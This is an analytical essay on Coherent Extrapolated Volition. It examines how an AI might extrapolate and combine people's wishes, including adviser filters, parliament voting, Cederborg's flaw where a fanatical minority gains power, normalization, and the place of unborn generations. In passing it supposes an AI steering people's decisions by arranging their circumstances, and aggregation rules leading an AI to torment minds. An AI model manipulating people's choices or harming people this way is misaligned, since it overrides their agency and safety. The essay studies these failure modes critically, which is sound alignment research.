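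If the AI follows the majority, it concludes that her volition is to stay when it excludes histories with advisers, and to leave when it uses only those histories. If it mixes the two kinds equally, she stays in 55% of histories, but she leaves in most of them once more than two thirds include advisers. Her dispositions are the same throughout, so the difference comes only from the filter.

There is a good case for either filter. Advisers might steer her, which would let the AI's influence back into a procedure meant to keep it out. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* argues that too much help from a superintelligence makes a decision illegitimate, so people have to work out important decisions for themselves. It allows people within a history to seek such help, but includes some histories where none is available.

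On the other hand, the advisers may have told her something she needed to know, such as that the shipyard teaches a craft she would love. Knowing more is the first improvement listed in the definition of CEV. The AI can't tell from the totals alone whether the advisers informed her or talked her into leaving.

The AI could admit only advisers that answer factual questions. This would rule out the crudest persuasion, but an adviser would still have to decide which facts to mention and which to put first. If the order of arguments can change a person's mind, the order of facts might too.

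CEV needs its own filter for the conversations it extrapolates. Yudkowsky expected that it might exclude some of the ways ideas spread, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. Few people would miss that, but there would be more disagreement about sermons, advertising and political campaigns. Someone who found her faith through a sermon may think that a version of herself who never heard it had missed the truth, while her brother may think the preacher manipulated her.

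### Letting the histories choose the filter

The woman seems the right person to decide whether histories with AI advisers should count, but her answer may depend on whether she has had an adviser. The choice is circular because the AI needs to consult the histories to decide which ones to consult.

A fixed point would be a filter that the people in the histories it admits would choose. If there are only two filters, one using histories without advisers and the other using histories with them, there are four possible cases:

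| What she would choose without advisers | What she would choose with advisers | Filters that are fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude advisers | Exclude advisers | Exclude |
| Admit advisers | Admit advisers | Admit |
| Exclude advisers | Admit advisers | Both |
| Admit advisers | Exclude advisers | Neither |

In the first two cases, she gives the same answer whichever filter the builders start with, so the circularity is harmless. In the third, she endorses whichever filter they start with, so their choice settles whether she stays in town. This could plausibly happen, since people who have never relied on an adviser may distrust one, and people who have always had one may think life without it would be ignorant. In the fourth, she always wants the filter that the AI isn't using, so the procedure switches back and forth forever.

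Yudkowsky faced a similar circularity over how the AI should judge wisdom. He thought it made no sense to ask which definition of wisdom you would choose if you were wiser, because the question uses the word it is meant to define. He thought you could instead ask which definition you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, then put the question to that resulting self, and repeat this until the answer settled.

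This avoids the circularity, because each step starts from something the previous step has settled. But it doesn't guarantee a single answer. There may be many possible answers, and the one the process reaches may depend on where it starts.

Yudkowsky thought that different initial definitions of volition might lead to different final ones, each consistent by its own standard. He suggested that the AI could survey them and extrapolate what humane philosophers would think of them, in case one was obviously best. If several remained, he was content as long as people ended up in a "Nice Place to Live".

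That is a reasonable answer as far as welfare goes. If people would love any of a thousand possible futures, it would be strange to reject them all because nobody could say which was best. The answer is less satisfactory for agency, because the people who will live in one of these futures don't get to choose which one.

A fixed point can also be bad. In some histories, the woman might join a sect that teaches its members to ignore outsiders. If the AI asks her there which histories should count, she picks the ones in which she belongs to the sect. The AI could reject her answer because the sect has manipulated her, but it would then be using a standard from outside those histories. The post leaves some room for this, because it refers questions of legitimacy "mostly" back to the person's own decisions.

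The best outside standard may be the judgement of the actual woman, before a dominant AI has influenced her. She could say which influences she would trust. She might accept her friends and a good library but refuse a recruiter for a sect. Her answer would reflect the accidents of her life so far, and she might know very little about AI advisers. But it would be her own, and starting from it would leave less for the builders to decide. They would still have to phrase the question and choose how large a majority of histories is enough.

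The AI's own actions create another circularity. Yudkowsky wanted CEV to look ahead for things that people would come to value, so that nothing done earlier would destroy them. But CEV would be one of the main forces shaping the future, and he was still working out how to prevent an infinite regress. Suppose the AI predicts that people will come to love living at sea, builds floating cities for them, and after some years they do love it. If it had predicted that they would love the mountains and built cities there, that might have come true as well. Whichever prediction the AI acted on could turn out to be accurate, but people's values before it acted wouldn't favour one over the other.

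### Acting only where methods agree

One reply is that the AI doesn't need a definite answer to every question. It could try many reasonable methods, act where they agree, and leave the rest to people's actual decisions. CEV's definition already has the AI act only where extrapolation converges. Suppose a storm will destroy the harbour unless the AI strengthens the sea wall, and the woman wants it strengthened in 99 of 100 histories, both with and without advisers. The AI can strengthen the wall and let her decide about the shipyard on Friday.

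On this approach, path dependence helps to protect agency. The more a person's decision depends on how she happens to think about it, the less the AI can claim to know it already, and the more reason it has to wait for her to decide. Someone who cares about human agency can therefore hope that extrapolation quite often fails to give one definite answer.

But somebody has to choose which methods must agree. If nine methods imply that the AI should strengthen the sea wall and a tenth, based on an eccentric theory of volition, implies that it shouldn't, the outcome depends on whether the tenth is on the list. The AI would do almost nothing if the list were long enough, but a short list could let it do whatever its builders' favourite methods supported.

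The AI could also find agreement by accident if it tried enough methods. Yudkowsky let it vary its method to find agreement, but required it to consider only a few possibilities, look only for coherence, and accept an answer that was good enough. A Last Judge would then check that the answer made sense.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why he was right to keep the search small. Suppose each method independently has a 10% chance of showing agreement where none exists. If the AI tries two methods, the chance of at least one false result is 19%. If it tries ten, the chance is 65%.

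On some questions, the AI can't wait for people to decide. Suppose the extrapolation methods disagree about whether people should be free to build a second AI as powerful as the first. Until humanity decides, the AI has to either allow the work or prevent it. If it allows the work, it may lose its power to protect anyone. If it prevents the work, it has already denied that freedom to those who wanted to build the second AI, at least for now.

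The AI can still influence a decision while it waits for someone to make it, so leaving decisions to people also requires a rule against arranging their circumstances. Even that rule wouldn't cover every effect, because strengthening the sea wall makes the town safer and also gives the woman a reason to stay.

If the extrapolation methods agreed on almost nothing, people would make their own decisions without the AI's help. Yudkowsky accepted that too much *spread*, or variation among plausible results, would make CEV unworkable, even for emergency aid. He guessed that people's volitions would be more likely to converge where the need was obvious. That seems right for dangers such as storms or a paperclip-making AI, but the need is much less obvious in many of the choices that would shape a civilisation.

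### Histories detailed enough to be lives

The AI has to work out all 100 histories to find out what the woman would decide in them. If it does this in enough detail, each history may contain a conscious person who lives through it. At fifty years each, the histories would then add up to 5,000 years of experience, including illness and bereavement, not counting anyone else in them. The AI may also have to work through a history to discover that something in it manipulates her, so someone may already have lived through the manipulation by the time the filter removes that history.

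The AI could use less detailed models. Yudkowsky pointed out that he could imagine other people, at least approximately, without creating new people.

But he worried that a ban on conscious simulations might introduce systematic biases or stop extrapolation from starting. It might also prevent the AI from predicting what people would decide on particular moral questions, including what counts as a conscious simulation, which the AI would need to know to obey the ban. He had no solution and suggested that people ask him again in a year.

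Requiring methods to agree wouldn't remove such a bias. If every permitted method uses simplified people who feel too little grief, the methods might all give the same wrong answer, that humanity would accept some terrible loss.

*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* treats lives of this kind more as a way for people to go on existing than as a drawback of consulting them. Some people might decide they want to be more than a "figment of superintelligent imagination", and the AI could take that decision into account like any other.

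But if the histories contain people, those people have a claim to agency too. In 30 of the histories without advisers, the woman leaves for the shipyard, where she may build ships and raise children. The AI counts those histories as a minority and concludes that she would rather stay. If it then stops the calculation, it ends the lives of everyone in those histories without asking whether they wanted to go on.

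## Giving each living person a say in the combined result

Even if the AI knew exactly what each of eight billion living people would want on reflection, it would still have to turn those wishes into one goal. People disagree about what should happen and about how to settle disagreements, so the AI's builders have to choose a rule for combining the wishes.

If the rule counts everyone equally, the woman in the harbour town has one eight-billionth of the say. Few people would expect a larger share on a question such as whether humanity should settle other planets. But her share is no larger on questions about her own life. If strangers want people like her to live inland, her wish to stay by the sea counts no more than any one stranger's wish.

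Suppose everyone votes on whether the AI should move one woman, and the eight billion other people each vote by tossing a fair coin. Her vote changes the result only if the others tie, which has a chance of about 1 in 112,000. If each coin instead favours moving her 51% of the time, the chance of a tie is effectively zero.

A majority could also use its votes to hurt a minority. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Thomas Cederborg imagined that 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. If the AI always picks the option that would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote, it would have to hurt the 49%, even though the majority hardly cares. In ordinary politics, such a majority would drop the plan if it risked a civil war, but a dominant AI could carry it out without putting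 the majority at risk.

Yudkowsky's original rules for CEV would have given the 49% some protection, because strong opposition could outweigh a mild preference. He then made those rules optional. Another way to protect minorities is to give the majority a reason to bargain with them.

### A parliament of delegates

Bostrom (2009) suggested an imaginary parliament to help a person decide what to do when they are unsure which moral theory is right. He called it a kind of metaphor and thought it left some details open. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gave it more definite rules.

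In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She thinks it 40% likely that only human welfare matters. She divides the other 60% among three views that all count against the pie, one of which also counts against the clams. In a parliament of 100, each view gets delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is, and the delegates can make deals before they vote. Newberry and Ord expected the delegates to settle on the curry, which many wouldn't choose first but none would strongly oppose.

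The delegates compromise because they expect a lottery, in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. Even a large majority then has a reason to offer a small group something, so that the group won't vote for an option the majority hates. But a real lottery would occasionally pick such an option anyway. Newberry and Ord therefore had the delegates bargain and vote in the belief that a lottery would decide, but made the option with the most votes win. Members of a real parliament would soon notice the deception, but Newberry and Ord can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't.

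On Arbital, Yudkowsky used the parliament to explain how CEV could be more than a majority vote. Each person would have a delegate, who could use that person's limited influence on whatever mattered most to them. Vegans, for example, wouldn't need to seize control of CEV to protect animals. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

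The delegates might vote on many questions separately or on everything at once. Separate votes can produce a cycle in which every option loses to another, as Newberry and Ord showed. Suppose one third of the delegates rank three options A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. A single vote on everything avoids this problem but settles the whole future in one bargain.

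### How 1% could take the whole future

Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) describes a serious flaw in this version of CEV. Yudkowsky added a note to Arbital that year with numbers that make the flaw easy to see.

Suppose 99% of people want a heaven that is worth +1 to each of them, compared with an empty future worth 0. The other 1% want to create a hell for everyone but themselves, which would be worth −100 to each of its victims. They aren't bluffing to get a better deal; this is what they really want. If every delegate votes for their own person's favourite future, the 99% expect the lottery to give them

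0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

The lottery is worth slightly less than 0 to the 99%, so their delegates would do better to accept a deal worth 0, in which the 1% use all the world's resources as they like and agree not to create the hell.

The result depends on how many people want the hell and on how bad it is:

| Share of people who want the hell | Value of the hell to each victim | What everyone else expects from the lottery |
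|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −100 | 0.899 |
| 1% | −100 | −0.01 |
| 2% | −100 | −1.02 |
| 0.0001% (8,000 people) | −1,000,000 | −0.000001 |

In the first case, everyone else would give up only about a tenth of what heaven is worth to them. In the third, they would accept a future as bad for them as heaven would have been good. The last row shows that a tiny group can have the same power as a larger one if it wants something terrible enough. The more harm people want to do to others, the more the parliament gives them.

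Cederborg's original example resembles the third case. A few fanatics think everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment, but they would trade a small chance of that punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. The heretics' delegates then vote for the lesser punishment because they think it is the best they can get. In one version of the lesser punishment, the AI creates 10<sup>15</sup> minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10<sup>15</sup> years. The heretics would agree to this as long as the AI could think of something far worse.

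A reviewer of the post thought a smaller example would have been clearer, with five people, some cake and one sadist who likes spanking. Suppose a share of the cake is worth 1 to each of the other four and a spanking is worth −10. The lottery gives each of them an 80% chance of cake and a 20% chance of a spanking, for an expected value of 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so they would let the sadist have all the cake to avoid it.

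The option with the most votes wins and no lottery takes place, so the 99% could have voted for heaven and got it. They lose the future because their delegates believe in a risk that doesn't exist. If the AI told the delegates that there is no lottery, the fanatics would lose their advantage, but a 51% majority would again have no reason to bargain.

The parliament works better in the setting Bostrom designed it for. Kira's moral theories conflict about dinner, but none of them recommends hurting the others. Cederborg argued that a group of billions is certain to include people who do want to hurt one another.

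In his Arbital note, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to have delegates bargain from the expectation of a lottery. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

### A say over wishes about oneself

Cederborg thought the fanatics' power came from a more general problem. When an AI combines the wishes of billions of people, no individual has any real influence over which wishes about them it adopts. He considered this lack of influence more important than the details of the voting rule, because a clever AI would find a way to achieve whatever goals it had for a person. He therefore requires that each person have meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts.

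He offered a modified parliament as one way to meet it. Under this proposal, the AI considers a preference about Steve only if the preference counts as concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI considering it. The same rule applies to everyone else.

Under this rule, the fanatics' delegates in Yudkowsky's calculation can no longer vote for a hell, and the worst they can do is take all the resources and leave everyone else with 0. The 99% then expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 from the lottery. They would give up about 1% of what heaven is worth to them to avoid the risk, so the fanatics' influence would roughly match their numbers.

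A commenter on the same post thought that the fanatics' preferences were objectively bad, and asked whether an AI should aim at what is good or at what people can agree on. An AI that aimed at what is good could ignore the fanatics, but its builders would first have to decide what is good, which CEV was supposed to avoid. Cederborg doesn't have to decide what is good, because the argument is only that Steve, who doesn't hate humanity and cares what kind of AI people build, has good reason to oppose an AI that gives him no say in its goals for him.

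The condition rules out more than torture. In Cederborg's 2025 post, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else wants him to stop liking it, and feels as strongly about this as he does. The AI can change him without side effects, and nobody has views about autonomy. An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave, while one that meets the condition will leave him alone. Cederborg concluded that no AI can both do what a group wants and meet the condition.

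The example leaves out the wish for freedom that Yudkowsky expected CEV to find. If most people thought Dave should decide what to do with his knuckles, CEV would probably leave him alone. But he would lose that freedom if other people's extrapolated selves were less tolerant than Yudkowsky hoped, whereas Cederborg's condition would protect him either way.

In reply to the objection that one man's habit should not override the will of humanity, Cederborg argued that humanity has no will until someone chooses a rule for combining people's wishes. A person whom an AI extrapolates badly already exists and can object, but there is no group mind to object before someone chooses a rule. One rule produces a "humanity" ruled by fanatics, and another produces one ruled by any majority that sticks together. He also compared people in a group to the cells in a body. If a man wants to transfer his mind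 to a computer and leave no living cells behind, doing what he wants is bad for every one of his cells. Similarly, doing what a group wants may be bad for its members.

Giving each person a say makes it harder to answer the objection that nobody can specify the conditions for extrapolation. Even if every person had one definite volition, the builders would still have to choose a rule for combining people's wishes.

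### Which wishes are about her

Cederborg thought his rule would work under any common-sense reading of its terms. That seems right for the fanatics, who want to hurt particular people, but other wishes are harder to classify.

Suppose a million people want the AI to turn the harbour into a container port. They have never heard of the woman, but their wish would end her way of life. If the rule covers only wishes that mention her, it doesn't protect her. It might also fail to cover the wish of someone who sincerely wants the universe to contain a certain amount of pain and doesn't care who feels it.

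If the rule instead covers every wish that would affect her, it covers nearly every wish. The port would also affect thousands of dockworkers, fishermen and shopkeepers. The AI would have to ignore the wish for a port unless each of them would approve of including that wish, or the wish qualified as concern for their well-being. It might have to ignore the wish to keep the old harbour for the same reason.

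The builders could look for something in between, such as covering wishes about her body, mind, home and closest relationships. That would protect her from the fanatics and Dave from his neighbours. But it wouldn't cover everything that matters to her, and an AI trying to hurt her could target whatever the builders had left out. In Cederborg's example of the 10<sup>15</sup> tormented minds, the AI hurts the heretic without ever touching her. To prevent this, the rule would have to treat wishes about those minds as wishes about the heretic, or protect the new minds themselves, even though the AI didn't extrapolate their volitions.

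The clause about well-being lets the AI count a wish over the woman's objection. It makes a difference only in such cases, because the AI may already count any wish she would approve of. Suppose her sister wants the AI to keep her off the water because sailing is dangerous. The wish is sincere and concerns her well-being, so the AI may count it even though she objects. The robots in *With Folded Hands* could defend nearly everything they do in the same way. A fanatic might believe that punishment purifies a heretic's soul. The AI would need a theory of well-being to decide whether the fanatic's wish to punish counts as concern for the heretic, and whoever supplied that theory would have power over everyone.

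Without the clause, the AI would count only those wishes about her that she would approve of. This would deal with her sister and the fanatic, but it might leave some people without help they need, since someone who hates himself might not approve of anyone's wish to see him well. The AI would also still work out her approval without asking her. On Enoch's account, such hypothetical consent can respect her deep commitments but can't give her the final say.

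Cederborg called his condition necessary for safety but not sufficient. It applies only to the wishes the AI adopts, so the AI could meet it and still make all of the woman's decisions, or harm her as a side effect of something else.

His case that the condition is necessary is less convincing. He argued that without such influence, Steve has no reason to expect the AI to want to help him rather than hurt him. But Steve may know something about how people feel towards strangers, and if most of them wish him well, he has some reason for hope. Their goodwill isn't enough under the parliament, where a tiny group can outweigh it. Under a different voting rule, or with a fixed list of rights, Steve might be fairly safe without any say over wishes about him, though he would still depend on the goodwill of others or on the people who wrote the list.

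### A man who wants only one thing

Instead of using a parliament, the AI could add up how strongly people feel about each option. Economists represent a person's preferences with a *utility function*, which gives each option a number. The units are arbitrary, so if Alice's numbers run from 0 to 1 and Ben's from 0 to 1,000, Ben doesn't necessarily care more. The AI therefore has to put everyone on a common scale before adding.

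Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord compared ways of giving everyone "equal say" in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020). They tentatively favoured rescaling the numbers that represent each person's preferences so that everyone's numbers have the same *variance*, a standard measure of spread. They focused on comparing moral theories, but thought their arguments also applied to comparing people.

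In Cederborg's 2025 post, Bob takes over an AI that uses this method. He wants one exact successor AI and thinks every alternative is equally worthless, so his ratings of the options are almost all the same. An ordinary person's ratings vary much more. They see many options as nearly ideal and many as nearly the worst possible, because slight changes to a good or bad world leave it about as good or bad as it was. The AI therefore has to stretch Bob's ratings enormously to match the spread of everyone else's.

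Suppose an ordinary person gives half of *N* options a score of 1 and the other half 0. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 0.5. The AI doubles the scores to bring it to 1, so a good option is 2 points better than a bad one. Bob gives one option 1 and the rest 0. His standard deviation is about 1/√*N*, so after rescaling his favourite is about √*N* points better than anything else. With a million options, that is about 1,000 points, enough to balance 500 ordinary people who all want the opposite. With more than about 2.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> options, he could outvote eight billion people, and there would be far more options than that if they included every possible design for a successor AI.

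Two other methods in the same paper would give Bob even more power, because his lead would grow in proportion to *N* rather than its square root. A simpler method sets everyone's worst option to 0 and best to 1, so Bob could never count for more than one other person, but Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors rejected it for other reasons. It wouldn't meet Cederborg's condition either, because it still adds up everybody's wishes about Dave's knuckles.

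A person can't easily make himself like Bob to gain power, because the AI is supposed to know what he really wants. But a single person as unusual as Bob could still decide everything, even though the method gives everyone an equal say in a statistical sense.

### Requiring that nobody loses

Another proposed repair keeps the parliament but lets delegates vote only for *Pareto improvements*, changes that make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Delegates could not vote to have an AI torment anyone, because that would make the victims worse off.

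Cederborg objected that no powerful AI could meet this standard for all of humanity. Whatever it did, including nothing, at least one person would consider the world worse for it, so the delegates would have no options to choose from.

Even with only two people, it could be impossible for an AI to leave everyone at least as well off, by their own standards, as they would be without it. Suppose a man believes that any AI with the power to punish heretics has a duty to do so, and would rather have no AI than one that doesn't. His neighbour is a heretic who would rather have no AI than one that punishes her. Such conflicts don't require hatred. Two believers might each hold that the same sacred stones must go into a different temple, and each might prefer no AI to one that builds the wrong temple.

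The difficulty comes from objections that nothing can outweigh. Suppose a fanatic dislikes each cake a heretic receives as much as he enjoys one himself. If nine heretics get one cake each and he gets eleven, he is still two cakes better off, so everyone gains. Fanatics and heretics already trade, so many of them must be willing to make such bargains. But the standard gives a veto to every living person, including those who won't bargain at all.

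The result also depends heavily on what the AI compares each option with. If the comparison is a world without the AI, the man who demands punishment objects to its existence. If it is a world in which the AI exists but does nothing, rejecting an option would not remove the AI, so he may have less reason to reject a cure for malaria. The AI would still have to satisfy everyone with some other absolute objection, and its builders would have chosen the comparison.

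*A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) studies the parliament as a problem in bargaining theory, where a deal generally depends on what each side gets if talks fail. The parliament settles failed talks by lottery, which gives too much power to people who want to do terrible harm. If the rule is instead that no one may be made worse off, nothing happens when talks fail, so anyone can stop everything by refusing every deal.

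### Whether hatred survives extrapolation

People might not keep such extreme preferences if they knew more and thought longer. Someone who wants heretics punished may believe in a god who demands it, and might stop wanting this if he knew everything the AI knew about the universe. Differences in upbringing and experience explain many moral disagreements, and extrapolation would reduce some of these differences. CEV would also leave out hatreds that people disown, such as Fred's hatred of Steve.

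This would greatly help the parliament. If 99% of the fanatics changed their minds, only 0.01% of humanity would still want the hell. Everyone else would expect 0.9999 − 0.01 = 0.9899 from the lottery, so they would give up only about 1% of what heaven is worth to them. But if the remaining fanatics wanted a hell 100 times worse, the lottery would again be worth slightly less than nothing to everyone else.

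Extrapolation would help much less if the AI had to satisfy everyone. If even one person in ten million kept an absolute objection, 800 people would have a veto.

Some hatreds may also survive extrapolation because they don't depend on any mistake. Learning more can correct a man's belief about what a god demands, but if he thinks that certain people deserve to suffer, there may be no fact that would change his mind. If he is also proud of his severity, the condition "more the people we wished we were" would make him more severe. If the builders looked for a method of extrapolation that made every fanatic harmless, they would be choosing the method for its result, which Yudkowsky regarded as a way of taking over the world.

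### A selfish majority

On Arbital, Yudkowsky considered what would happen if most people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation. Suppose 90% of humanity would accept a world in which they had rights themselves but could own artificial people as slaves and hurt them. Even a parliament wouldn't stop them, because they would enjoy this power so much that their desire for it would outweigh the minority's strong opposition.

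The usual reasons for sharing power are weaker in this case. Sharing it with the 90% would be fair to them, but not to the artificial people they would hurt. Leaving the 90% out wouldn't betray the project's supporters, since in this example the 90% neither supported the project nor gave it permission. The other 10% wouldn't regard the majority's extrapolated judgement as better than their own.

Cederborg's condition might not help the victims, because they don't exist yet when the AI combines people's wishes. To protect them, the builders would have to extend the condition to anyone the AI or its beneficiaries might create.

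Yudkowsky's answer was to let the CEV of the project's contributors vote yes or no on everyone's CEV. If the vote was no, the AI would extrapolate humanity again, leaving out the parts of people's volitions that wouldn't care about others if they had unchecked power. A second no would shut the AI down. He wanted the contributors to reject only results that were too horrible to allow, so the AI would remove from their volitions any thought that they might do better with the second version or by starting again after a shutdown. It would also remove everyone else's worries about a veto, so that these couldn't influence what they wanted.

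He defended the second extrapolation as a kind of poetic justice. Suppose Alice, who contributed nothing, demands that the AI include the part of her that would ignore everyone else if it had power. If it is acceptable to act without regard for others, she can't complain when the contributors leave that part out. This is a good answer to Alice, but not to someone else who contributed nothing, would never have ignored anyone, and still gets no vote on whether everyone's CEV goes ahead.

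The check can end in everyone's CEV, the second version or a shutdown, so the contributors' votes give them at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence. Yudkowsky set the same limit for programmers with an off switch. The contributors can reject a future ruled by fanatics but can't design a future of their own. However, unless they had agreed on a plan beforehand, a shutdown would put the living contributors alone back in charge of what to do next.

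The contributors wouldn't have equal power either. Yudkowsky suggested weighting them by what they achieved, by what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, or by how much they did out of what they could have done. Depending on the formula, a billionaire who gave 1% of her fortune might count for far more or far less than an engineer who gave ten years of his life. The builders would also need a rule for combining the contributors' volitions, so they would face the original problem again with a smaller group. If they used the same flawed rule for both groups, the check might not reveal the flaw.

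### Alternatives to equal weight

Yudkowsky defended counting all living people equally partly because it is a *Schelling point*, an option people can settle on because it stands out. Before anyone knows the results, Alice can hardly persuade Carol and Dennis that the AI should follow her volition instead of Bob's, so they might as well agree to include everyone. He included young children and remote tribes that have never heard of AI, even though they can't take part in the agreement. They will live in the future the AI shapes, and it would seem unkind to ignore them.

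A commenter on Arbital replied that equal weight for living people was one of many defensible rules. Someone might want to include every creature the AI could plausibly extrapolate, or every human who has ever lived. A woman with many children might want to give weight to future generations. A rich person might say people should keep the influence they already have. The commenter didn't think any of these rules stood out clearly enough to make people stop arguing for the others.

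The commenter also questioned whether equal weight would keep the peace, which was one of Yudkowsky's reasons for it. Almost every AI researcher, investor and regulator has more influence today than an equal share would give them. If the aim is to avoid a fight over AI, it might work better to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to break the agreement. That would favour people who could cause the most trouble, and rewarding threats is dangerous, as the example of the parliament showed. But a fair rule may never take effect if powerful people won't accept it.

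A very rich future might make this dispute less important. If people mostly want happy, normal lives, the AI could provide them for everyone, whatever the weights. The commenter accepted this but pointed out that many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world. One person may want distant galaxies full of people, while another may want them left untouched. No amount of wealth can satisfy both.

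The choice of weights could shift an enormous amount of power. If weight followed present influence, someone with 1% of the world's influence would count for 80 million times as much as under equal weighting. The choice makes much less difference to the woman in the harbour town. Even if the AI counted her a hundred times, she would have one eighty-millionth of the total, and strangers could still outvote her on whether she should live by the sea. She would gain far more if the AI didn't let them vote on that question.

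## People born after the AI's goal is fixed

A hundred years after the AI adopts its goal, a girl is born in the harbour town. The AI couldn't extrapolate her volition because she did not yet exist, but she may live under that goal for as long as anyone whose volition it did extrapolate.

If a girl is born after the AI's goal is fixed, her own wishes don't count toward that goal. She is represented only through the wishes earlier people had for their successors, all of which the AI counted. Many of those people surely hoped that later generations would be happy and free. Others hoped that they would be devout or would keep the old trades going.

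There would soon be many people like her. At 130 million births a year, which is close to the present rate, it would take 62 years for more people to have been born under the AI than the eight billion alive when it started.

### Why the base stops at the living

Arbital defends the base mainly against proposals to add animals, the dead or minds elsewhere in the universe. It gives no separate answer about the unborn, but some of its reasons also apply to them.

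One reason to include only living people's volitions is caution. If the builders include animals by mistake, the mistake may be permanent, because the animals' volitions will help decide what happens next. If including them is right, living people should reach that conclusion on reflection, and the AI can act on it. Yudkowsky imagined a majority deciding in a later round whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees, and a majority could do the same for people born later. But this relies on the goodwill of the living, who lose nothing by leaving later people out.

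Another reason is that the dead can't withdraw their support from the project, so the living can agree on a simple boundary without them. Arbital's example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who can no longer object. The girl can't object in advance either. She will be able to object later, but by then the AI will no longer need anyone's support.

People born after the AI starts will also live in the future it shapes, which was one reason for including infants and remote tribes in the extrapolation. Yet an infant born the day before the AI starts gets a full share of influence, while one born the day after gets none.

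### Adding the unborn

The builders could try to extrapolate the values of everyone who will ever live. The AI would then need to know who those people are, but that depends on what it does. In *On the abolition of man* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith credits Derek Parfit with the point that choices affecting future generations nearly always change which people will exist. If the AI reroutes a coast road, couples meet on different days and have different children. The builders would therefore need a list of future people to set the AI's goal, but who is on that list depends on the goal.

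The same problem arises if an AI counts votes to decide whether to build cities at sea or in the mountains. Suppose six billion living people favour the oceans and four billion the mountains, and another 90 billion will grow up wherever the AI builds and love it there. Then 96 billion of the 100 billion people will favour the oceans if the AI chooses them, and 94 billion will favour the mountains if it chooses those. Living people alone would choose the oceans, but if the AI also counts people not yet born, either choice would have overwhelming support.

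Counting every possible person doesn't help, because there are possible people with every set of values, and nothing determines how many of each to count. The AI could instead count the people who would have been born if it had never acted. That list doesn't depend on its goal, but the AI would mostly be counting the values of people who will never exist instead of those of the people who are actually born.

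### Power over successors

C. S. Lewis described a more general form of this problem in *The Abolition of Man*, a book about education and morality. He argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is power that some people hold over others. Contraception, for example, lets the living decide who will exist after them.

Each generation has some of this power over the next, because it raises the children and alters the world they inherit. The children limit that power by rejecting part of what they receive. Lewis asked what would happen if one generation learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased. He concluded that the descendants would be "weaker, not stronger", because although they might own wonderful machines, the earlier generation would already have decided how they would use them. He expected a small group within that earlier generation, whom he called the conditioners,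 to use this power.

CEV partly addresses the power of a small group by counting everyone alive and trying to limit the programmers to a few bits of influence. It does much less about the power of one generation over the rest. Carlsmith points out that even if everyone in the world took part in a fair decision about the future's values, they would be a tiny number compared with the people affected.

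Lewis also cared about why people shape their successors. He believed that an objective moral law, which he called the Tao, binds teachers and pupils alike, and that rule without such a law is tyranny. He compared a teacher who passes on the Tao to an old bird teaching a young one to fly. The conditioners no longer believe in it, so he compared them to poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

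Carlsmith finds this notion of tyranny too broad, since it would condemn every parent who doubts that morality is objective. A parent can't simply respect a small child's existing values, because the child is still "somewhere in between a lump of clay and a fully-formed agent" and someone has to help create the child's values.

Carlsmith also argues that a person can be free even if someone else chose to create him for his values. In his example, you can create either someone who cares about paperclips or someone who loves joy, and give that person a machine that can produce either. You create the lover of joy because you know he will use the machine to produce joy. Nobody has altered his mind against his wishes, as you would if you broke into the house of someone who loves paperclips and rewired her brain. He can think for as long as he likes, and nobody will stop him if he decides to make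 paperclips. Carlsmith concludes that both you and the person you created chose freely.

This convincingly defends the individual's freedom. The machine produces joy because he decides that it should, so he has agency in the ordinary sense. But Lewis's claim about generations still holds. If the founders can pick their successors from all possible people, they can pick those who will freely decide everything as the founders would like. Later decisions would then lead only to outcomes the founders had already chosen. Carlsmith accepts that tyranny over the future remains possible, for example if a dictator fills it with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime.

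### How an AI differs from a parent

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (2003), in *The Future of Human Nature*, objected to parents designing their children's genes. He thought people must be able to see themselves as authors of their own lives, and that a designer interferes with this by changing the starting point of someone's identity "in an asymmetrical and irrevocable way" (quoted in Times Higher Education, *Will we be the authors of our lives?*). The child can't design the parents in return or undo what they did.

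Chance matters in this argument because, as *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas* explains, Habermas used "human nature" partly to mean whatever people are given without anyone choosing it. He made an exception for preventing serious disease. According to *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom*, he thought parents could presume a child's consent to avoiding an extreme evil that everyone would reject, but not to acquiring a trait the parents happened to value.

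The obvious reply is that all parents shape their children. *Existentialism and My 'Postwolf' Dachshund*, a 2025 article on genetic engineering, notes that parents decide on schooling, religion and medical treatment, sometimes strongly against the child's wishes, and that nobody looks for presumed consent. *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* reports that Habermas contrasts designed genes, which are permanent, with upbringing such as piano lessons. But some upbringing is also hard to undo. Metapsychology's review of Habermas's book *The Future of Human Nature* gives the example of parents who train a small child so intensively for professional tennis that she is fit for nothing else. Habermas accepted that if designing a child for one career is objectionable, such training is too.

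An AI that guided children's upbringing would be far more precise than any parent. Parents who plan for their child to become a concert pianist often see her choose another career. Such imprecision leaves room for a child's temperament to change the result. An AI's precision would be troubling when applied to her values, because the AI would account for her temperament and still produce the values it planned.

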